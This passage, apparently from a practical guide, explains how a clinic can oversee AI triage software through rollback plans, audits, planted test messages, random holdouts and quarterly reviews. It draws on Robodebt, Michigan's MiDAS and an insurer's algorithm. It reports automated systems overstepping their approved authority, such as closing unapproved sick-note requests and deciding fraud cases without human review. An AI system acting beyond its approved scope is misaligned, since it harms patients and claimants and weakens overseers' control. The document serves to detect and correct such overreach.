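A rollback needs enough nurses, and they must still be in the habit of sorting messages without help. The best-known evidence that people can lose such a habit comes from a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, which looked at doctors who perform colonoscopies. AI software that highlights suspicious growths had become part of the doctors' routine, but they still did some procedures without it. Sánchez reports that the study covered 1,443 of these unassisted procedures by 19 doctors. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% before the AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards.

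The size of that fall is uncertain, with HMP Global Learning Network reporting a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study compared two periods and had no group of doctors who never used AI, so something other than AI could explain the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone caused the change.

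A Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. The trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the procedures in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

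| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results after the AI was removed differed significantly from its results before the AI was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary, because the 2025 study tested doctors who were still using AI for other patients. The first days after a rollback may therefore be the most dangerous, and performance may recover as staff practise.

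The Norwegian result is less reassuring than it appears. The confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the fall in the 2025 study. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. Finding growths on a screen is a different skill from judging a patient's message, so neither study can be used to predict how nurses would perform.

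The clinic can measure how well its nurses triage on their own, because they already judge 2,000 symptom messages a month, including 320 urgent ones, before seeing the software's flag. If they miss a growing share of the urgent ones on first reading, they need more practice without the software. This check doesn't cover appointment messages, which staff rarely see, so the clinic could give each nurse a short set of old ones to sort every quarter.

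A drill tests the arrangements around the nurses. Once a quarter, the duty nurse could turn off the flags for half a working day and start the fallback. The clinic would time the switch and check that no messages arriving during it get lost. About 230 messages arrive in half a day. At three minutes each, they take 11.5 hours of nurse time, so three nurses working four hours each could just about keep up. About nine of the messages would be urgent, which is too few to estimate a miss rate. The clinic should announce the first drill and have a second nurse ready to look for urgent messages if the queue grows.

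### Stopping too soon or too late

An unnecessary rollback can also hurt patients. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of TREWS, a sepsis warning system, that covered more than 590,000 hospital visits. The death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. This doesn't prove that switching off TREWS would raise the death rate by that much, because the patients whose alerts got a quick response may have differed from the others. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* also reports lower mortality with an alert. Nurses passed on about 55% of the alerts to doctors, and those patients were more likely to receive antibiotics in time, which could explain the lower mortality.

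The clinic can estimate how sure it needs to be before it stops. Measured in false alarms, with a miss counting as 19, its software normally costs 1,200 a month and the old process 1,440. Stopping healthy software for a month therefore costs 240. But if misses have jumped to 200, keeping the software costs 200 × 19 + 440 = 4,240, which is 2,800 more than the old process. With *p* for the probability that misses have really jumped, stopping is better when

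*p* × 2,800 > (1 − *p*) × 240, which means *p* > 0.08

The lead should stop the software if she thinks the chance of such a collapse is more than 8%. For a small decline, such as misses rising to 60, keeping the software would cost only 140 more than the old process, so she would need to be at least 63% sure of the decline before stopping it.

These figures leave out the corrections that staff make and the confusion of switching between two ways of working. They are also based on stopping the system for a month, although a check might confirm or rule out a failure within days. Even so, they show why the lead can act on a suspicion of sudden failure but should wait for the quarterly figures when the decline is slow.

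A partial rollback does less harm than a full one if the stop turns out to be a mistake. If the lead suspects only the automatic closing, turning it off adds about 33 hours of skimming a month, but the flags still help nurses find urgent messages. If she had to turn off everything or nothing, she would be more likely to wait too long.

### The clinic's rollback plan

The clinic should write the plan while the software is working well, and keep a copy somewhere staff can reach if the computers fail.

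| Part of the plan | Rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Any measure reaches its stop level, a patient suffers serious harm that a wrong priority may have caused, or somebody discovers an unapproved change to the software |
| Who may stop it without asking | The duty nurse can turn off automatic closing; the clinical lead or her deputy can withdraw any part of the system |
| Time limit | 15 minutes for automatic closing, and the same day for flags |
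| Fallback | Nurses read symptom and medicine messages in order of arrival, trained receptionists skim appointment messages, and clinicians read questions about test results |
| Notice | Whoever stops the system tells everyone on shift what is off, when it stopped, what to do instead and whom to ask; the practice manager tells the supplier the same day |
| Past cases | The lead lists the affected messages within one working day, and a nurse starts with those the software closed |
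| Review date | Within ten working days, the lead decides whether to repair, replace or abandon the system |

If the lead withdraws the flags, automatic closing has to stop too, because the flags keep urgent appointment messages from being closed unread. Without the review date, an emergency arrangement could last for months because nobody had decided what should follow it.

Before turning the software back on, the clinic should know what went wrong and be able to reproduce the fault by running old messages through the faulty version. The repaired version should handle the same messages correctly and outperform the fallback on other checked messages. The review of past cases should also be finished, because it may reveal a second fault.

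The lead should be the one to approve the software's return, because the manager who bought it has a reason to want it back. If one wrong setting caused the problem and restoring the old one demonstrably fixes it, she could allow the return within days. A new model should go through shadow mode again, with the same three-month wait before it may close appointment messages.

If nobody finds the cause, the software may still be useful for putting symptom messages in order, provided nurses read every message the same day. It shouldn't close anything, because the clinic would have no way of knowing whether the fault was gone.

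## Regular reviews that detect automation overreach

The clinic's rollback plan starts when a measure reaches its limit or a patient is harmed. A triage system can overreach for a year without triggering the plan. Staff may let it handle work that nobody approved, or stop checking its advice, while measured error rates barely change. To detect this, the clinic has to review the system on fixed dates, even when nothing has gone wrong, and compare what it does with what the clinic approved.

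### Five forms of overreach

| Form | Measure | Data source |
|---|---|---|
| The system handles new types of case | Share of cases that fit no row of the authority table | A random sample that a nurse sorts by hand |
| Staff treat advice as a decision | How often a nurse who first disagreed with the software ends up following it | First judgements and final decisions in the override log |
| The system closes a growing share unread | Closed cases that nobody opened, as a share of all cases | Opening times in the override log |
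| Reviewers approve faster than they can read | Share of decisions that took less time than reading the message would | Opening and decision times, and the length of each message |
| Targets punish disagreement | Share of staff who expect trouble if they override the software | An anonymous survey, read alongside staff targets and contracts |

A nurse has to sort the sample by hand because the software's own categories can hide a new type of case. If patients start using the message form to ask for sick notes, the software may file these requests under "appointments and forms" and close them. Its monthly counts will then show only a rise in appointment messages.

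A nurse who often drops her first judgement in favour of the software's may be right to do so, if the software is usually right when they disagree. The clinic should therefore also check what she does when the software is wrong, which requires cases with known answers.

Reading speed gives a rough minimum time for a proper review. At four words a second, a 100-word message takes 25 seconds to read, so a nurse who approves it after eight hasn't read it all. She may not have needed to if the first line mentions crushing chest pain, so a rising share of very fast decisions is more informative than the share in any one month. Batch approval is an extreme case. Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down* describes insurance reviewers who study the complex claims, glance at the rest and approve the batch, after which the system records a name and a time. The company CureIS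 Healthcare produced the article, which gives no figures for how common this is.

NaviHealth reportedly demanded that nursing-home stays end within 1% of the predicted length, but targets can be less direct. A manager who displays each nurse's agreement rate on a screen also sets a target, even if nobody writes it down.

### Why incident reviews miss slow change

Most organisations already review serious mistakes, but these reviews start with a harm that somebody noticed and trace it back through one case. Slow overreach has no such starting point. If the share of messages closed unread rises from 60% to 78% over a year, the increase is about 1.5 percentage points a month, and each month looks much like the last. Overreach can even reduce the number of reported incidents, because a nurse can't report a mistake in a message she never opened.

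Incident reviews also tend to end with a fix for the case at hand. After the software closes a message about chest pain, the clinic might add "chest pain" to its list of danger words without asking whether the software should close that type of message at all. Ten reviews could each end in a sensible fix while the software's share of the work kept growing.

A regular review will also miss slow change if it compares each quarter only with the one before. The clinic should keep the figures from the month it approved the authority table and compare every later quarter with those.

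### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme grew in stages. It began as a pilot in early 2015 and ran under several names until late 2019, according to Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits. The agency compared the income that recipients reported with their tax records. If a difference remained unexplained, it calculated some debts by averaging the income in the tax record.

Averaging creates false debts for people with irregular work. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then claims benefits for the other half and correctly reports no income. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over 26 fortnights, so she seems to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits.

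The robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, about A$4,300 each, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. In 2020 the government decided to reduce to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024). A royal commission, Australia's most formal kind of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that the scheme had produced inaccurate results and hadn't followed the income rules in social security law.

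Officials were warned from the beginning. In January and February 2015, the social services department told the department designing the scheme that the scheme would need a change in the law, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. The commission found that the proposal later put to Cabinet was misleading. Once the scheme was running, tribunals rejected income averaging in numerous cases and several oversight bodies held inquiries, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended a full evaluation before any expansion.

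The volume of work was another warning. Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand, according to barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a blog post that quotes the commission's report at length. The automated scheme could send about 20,000 notices a week, too many for staff to give each one the attention that the old files received.

Each quarter, reviewers could have exposed the fault by checking 50 randomly chosen debts against payslips. They could also have read that quarter's tribunal decisions together, which would have made it much harder to treat each one as an isolated loss. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government set up a system for bringing significant tribunal decisions to senior officials, improve how frontline staff give feedback, and consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions.

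But more information might not have stopped the scheme, because some of its planners had heard the legal objection before it started. A review also needs someone from outside the organisation and someone with the authority to stop the system.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency averaged income too. Its computer system, MiDAS, checked benefit claims for fraud and imposed penalties. According to Bridge Michigan, it was designed to work without human oversight. About 50,000 fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015, involving some 40,000 people, later had to be re-examined.

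MiDAS had decided more than 20,000 of these cases without staff involvement. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that when the state checked automated findings, 93% were wrong. Staff had some involvement in the other 28,000 or so. By May 2017 the agency had re-examined 14,454 of those and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a quarter and treated the result as proof of work in weeks when the claimant had reported none.

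The cases that reached staff may have been stronger to begin with, so the difference between 93% and 47.5% doesn't measure how much the staff helped. A reversal also doesn't prove the claimant was honest, because the agency reversed averaging cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often failed to do. Even so, an agency that has to withdraw almost half of its staff-assisted fraud findings can't count that assistance as a safeguard.

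Checking ten randomly chosen automated findings by hand in the first quarter would have been enough to reveal the problem. With an error rate of 93%, at least seven of the ten would almost certainly have been wrong. The agency took nearly two years, until August 2015, to stop the automatic decisions.

Appeals gave only a late and incomplete warning. According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), a state auditor's review in February 2016 found that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld. The auditor later found that the agency had failed to notify people properly in 2014, so they couldn't appeal in time. Judging MiDAS by the number of appeals would therefore have understated its errors.

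### An insurer's algorithm in court

UnitedHealth is fighting a lawsuit over whether an algorithm's predictions were used to decide coverage. The families of two deceased patients filed the case in 2023 over nH Predict, naviHealth's algorithm for predicting lengths of stay. They allege that it overrode physicians' judgement and led the insurer to end payment for necessary care too early. The company says claims that naviHealth is used to make such coverage decisions "are false", according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

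UnitedHealth Group opposed the plaintiffs' request for documents in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), but on 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge granted the request at least in part for six of the seven categories. The case was still in preparation that September, when the judge let the company amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts, according to the minutes in US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group Inc* (2026).

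A person could sign every refusal under either description of the tool. A more useful test would be to check when payment ended for patients whose own doctors recommended a longer stay than the algorithm predicted. If payment nearly always ended around the predicted day, the prediction was determining the outcome in practice.

The share of appeals that succeed, which critics of automated refusals often cite, is a biased measure of error because patients choose whether to appeal. Suppose an insurer refuses 10,000 requests, 1,000 of them wrongly. One in five of the wrongly refused patients appeals, making 200 appeals, and one in 100 of the others does, making 90. If the insurer reverses 180 of the first group and nine of the second, 65% of appeals succeed, although only 10% of refusals were wrong. The appeals correct only 180 of the 1,000 mistakes, since many ill patients give up or never understand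 that they can appeal.

Michigan's figures show the same kind of gap. If the findings the agency hadn't yet re-examined resembled those it had, about two-thirds of all its fraud findings were unsound, compared with 92% of those that people appealed. Some reversals also depend on information the agency didn't have when it made the decision, as 22.5% of those in the staff-assisted cases did. To estimate the error rate, an insurer should have independent doctors judge a random sample of refusals, including those nobody appealed.

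### Planted cases with known answers

Random samples show whether past decisions were right. An organisation can also plant a particular mistake to find out whether staff would catch it. Airports have done this for years with threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was planted. If it was, she checks the bag again without the added image; otherwise, staff search the bag.

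*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analysed 1,199,838 planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The system added them to 2.9% of bags. The study compared the results with almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more planted images also did better in the covert tests, with almost 50% higher odds of finding the real item for an increase of one standard deviation in their score.

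The planted images were easier to find than the real items, of which screeners found 79%. If a clinic's nurses catch 90% of planted messages, they may therefore catch a smaller share of real ones. The images also became less useful over the four years, as the screeners' average score rose. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had improved or had started to recognise the images. They recommend replacing the easy images once the average approaches 90%.

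Planting cases matters most where real ones are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched images for a target. Earlier experiments had found that making targets rare could raise the share people missed from 10% to 30% or 40%. The combined results suggest that when targets are rare, people can still tell a target from a harmless object but require more evidence before reporting one. Professionals didn't differ reliably from novices. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, so the true effect may be weaker than the published average.

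The clinic's nurses work under both conditions. Of the flagged messages, 45% are urgent, so nurses expect to find urgent ones. Of the 3,760 unflagged messages they read each month, only 34 are urgent, or less than 1%. If nurses respond to rarity as people do in image searches, they will overlook urgent messages mainly in the unflagged group.

The clinic could therefore plant two kinds of test message. An urgent message without a flag tests whether staff read the unflagged queue carefully. A harmless message with a flag tests whether they approve flags automatically. Both should resemble the clinic's real mistakes, with names and details changed, because a nurse who spots "crushing chest pain" may still miss "winded on the stairs since Sunday".

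The study of agreement between nurses takes two and a half hours a month and needs only two months. After that, the same hours can cover 30 planted messages a month, which take two minutes each to prepare and three minutes each to read. If staff catch 81 of the 90 messages planted in a quarter, the team's true catch rate for messages like these is probably between 82% and 95%.

The results are weak evidence about any individual's performance. Buser and colleagues found that each screener needed about 100 planted images for even a rough comparison with other screeners, and more than 200 on average before managers could reasonably base consequences on the score. Five nurses sharing 30 messages a month would take almost a year and a half to reach 100 each.

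Planted cases also measure attention better than they improve it. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, had volunteers search artificial images for simulated tumours. Either two people searched each image, or one person did, with planted targets added to raise the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%. The volunteers with planted targets found more of the original targets but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they got better at telling targets from non-targets. The clinic's 30 planted messages would raise the share of urgent messages in the unflagged queue only from 0.9% to 1.7%, which is unlikely to change what nurses expect.

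Staff should know that the clinic plants messages, but not which ones. A nurse who upgrades a planted message must learn that it isn't real before she tries to ring the patient. The clinic can report the misses in a monthly summary. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every item was associated with greater reluctance to report rare targets, probably because nearly all of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. They found no such link for occasional summaries, although that result comes from a single publication.

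### Random holdouts

In a random holdout, staff handle some randomly chosen cases without the system. The clinic can then see what would happen if it switched the system off, without doing so for everyone.

The safest holdout uses messages that the software would close unread. Each month, the clinic could send a random 200 of these to trained receptionists, who would skim them in an hour and 40 minutes and pass anything worrying to a nurse. Unlike an audit of old messages, this can find urgent messages in time to help the patient. At the usual rate of two urgent messages in 3,990, the receptionists would see one about every ten months. If the rate jumped to 40 in 3,990, they would see about two a month, so the holdout could reveal a collapse in the software's performance but not a slow decline.

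Hiding flags is riskier, because a nurse may miss a message that the software would have caught. The nurses' first judgements on symptom messages provide much of the same information without this risk, since the flag appears a moment later. However, a nurse who knows a flag is coming may put less effort into her first answer.

Only a holdout in which the flag is never shown can reveal whether this happens. Hiding the flag on one symptom message in 20 would give the clinic 100 messages a month, about 16 of them urgent. A year would yield roughly 190 urgent messages, barely enough to distinguish a catch rate of 90% from one of 80%. The Copenhagen trial of cardiac-arrest alerts, which hid alerts from some dispatchers at random, needed more than 300 confirmed arrests in each group and still couldn't show whether the alerts helped. For a small clinic, hiding flags probably isn't worth the risk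 to patients. A national helpline could learn much more from it and have a second nurse check each hidden flag within minutes.

### Four quarters at another clinic

A second hypothetical clinic also receives 10,000 messages a month and flags 800, but it has let its software close more of them. The software learns from staff decisions and closes a message when it predicts with high confidence that staff would have closed it.

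| Quarter | Messages closed unread | Median time to review a flag | Flags that staff override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 95 seconds | 25% |
| 2 | 66% | 68 seconds | 19% |
| 3 | 72% | 41 seconds | 14% |
| 4 | 78% | 22 seconds | 9% |

A manager could present these figures as a success. Better software would raise fewer false alarms, so staff would override fewer flags and confirm the rest more easily. The software could also safely close more messages.

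Inattentive staff would produce the same table. In 22 seconds, a nurse can read about 88 words but doesn't have time to open the patient's record. If she confirms flags out of habit, overrides fall even though the flags haven't improved. Software that learns from her decisions will then count the lack of overrides as approval, assign higher confidence scores and close more messages.

To separate the two explanations, the clinic has to look at wrong flags. Suppose for simplicity that staff never reject a correct flag and that in the first quarter they rejected every wrong one, so 25% of flags were wrong. Three situations in the fourth quarter would give an override rate of 9%. The last two columns show what the clinic could expect from two tests. In one, a second nurse judges 100 messages whose flags staff accepted, without knowing they were flagged. In the other, the clinic plants 50 harmless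 messages that carry a flag.

| Fourth quarter | Flags that are wrong | Wrong flags that staff reject | Accepted flags the second nurse rejects | Planted flags that staff reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better software, careful staff | 9% | All | 11 of 100 | 50 of 50 |
| Somewhat better software, less careful staff | 15% | 60% | 16 of 100 | 30 of 50 |
| Unchanged software, inattentive staff | 25% | 36% | 25 of 100 | 18 of 50 |

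The second nurse rejects 11 flags even in the best case because the table uses the 11% error rate from the earlier example of two nurses. Her results would probably distinguish the first situation from the last, but the difference between 11 and 16 could easily be due to chance. The planted flags distinguish all three situations and are the better test of attention, while the second nurse's judgements show how many real false alarms are getting through. If staff fail the test with planted flags while the real flags turn out to be accurate, patients are safe for now, but nobody would catch the next bad update.

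Neither test covers the 7,800 messages a month that the software closes without anyone reading them, up by 1,800 a month from the first quarter. The clinic should first check whether its authority table lets the software close the types of message behind the increase. If it doesn't, the software is overreaching, however accurate it is. If it does, the clinic should still audit the closures. Finding no urgent messages among about 3,000 of them would show that the rate of urgent messages is probably below one in 1,000. Skimming that many would take 25 hours.

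### The quarterly retrospective

The first clinic can review all this evidence in a retrospective, a scheduled 90-minute meeting about how the system and its users behaved over the past quarter. The clinical lead chairs it because she can withdraw the software's authority. The practice manager, two nurses, a pharmacist and a receptionist also attend, and the nurses take turns so that everyone who reads messages comes at least once a year. A clinician from another clinic provides an outside view. The supplier answers technical questions and leaves before the group decides anything.

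Before the meeting, the temporary nurse who carries out the quarterly audit prepares 60 cases without seeing what the software or the staff decided:

- 20 random messages that the software closed unread
- 20 random messages on which staff accepted the software's advice
- 10 random overrides
- 10 messages of whichever type has grown fastest

Every serious miss and complaint also goes on the list. Sixty cases are too few to measure error rates, which come from the audit, but they can reveal a change in scope. If one in ten closures were of a type nobody had approved, 20 closures would include at least one of that type 88% of the time. The 60 cases take three hours, and attending takes the nurses and the pharmacist away from four and a half hours of reading, so one extra day of the temporary nurse's time covers both.

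The group then compares each row of the authority table with the log, the survey, the planted messages and the 60 cases. The findings here are invented.

| Message type | Approved arrangement | What happened | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | Software orders the queue; nurses read everything the same day | Messages were left unread on three evenings | The manager adds an evening shift by 1 February |
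| Medicines | Software recommends a nurse or pharmacist; staff decide | Staff accepted 99% of recommendations in a median of six seconds | The lead plants 20 wrong recommendations in January |
| Test results | Software sends unflagged questions to a clinician, who reads them within two days | Two clinicians took four days | A nurse reads any list that is two days old |
| Appointments and forms | Software closes unflagged messages | It also closed 140 requests for sick notes | The software stops closing these today |

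The group can keep, narrow or widen the software's authority in each row of the table. Narrowing takes effect immediately, while widening requires the same shadow-mode evidence as the original approval. If practice differs from the table, the group must change one or the other, because a table that staff know is wrong will soon be useless. If the members can't agree, the narrower authority applies until the next meeting.

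Each decision needs a named person, a date and a measure that should change as a result. The next retrospective starts with a check of these decisions against the log. For the sick notes, the log should show that the software has closed none since the meeting; marking the action "done" in the minutes isn't enough. If the measure hasn't changed after two quarters, the software loses its authority over that type of message until someone fixes the problem. Once a year, the clinician from the other clinic picks a completed action at random and checks it in the log herself.
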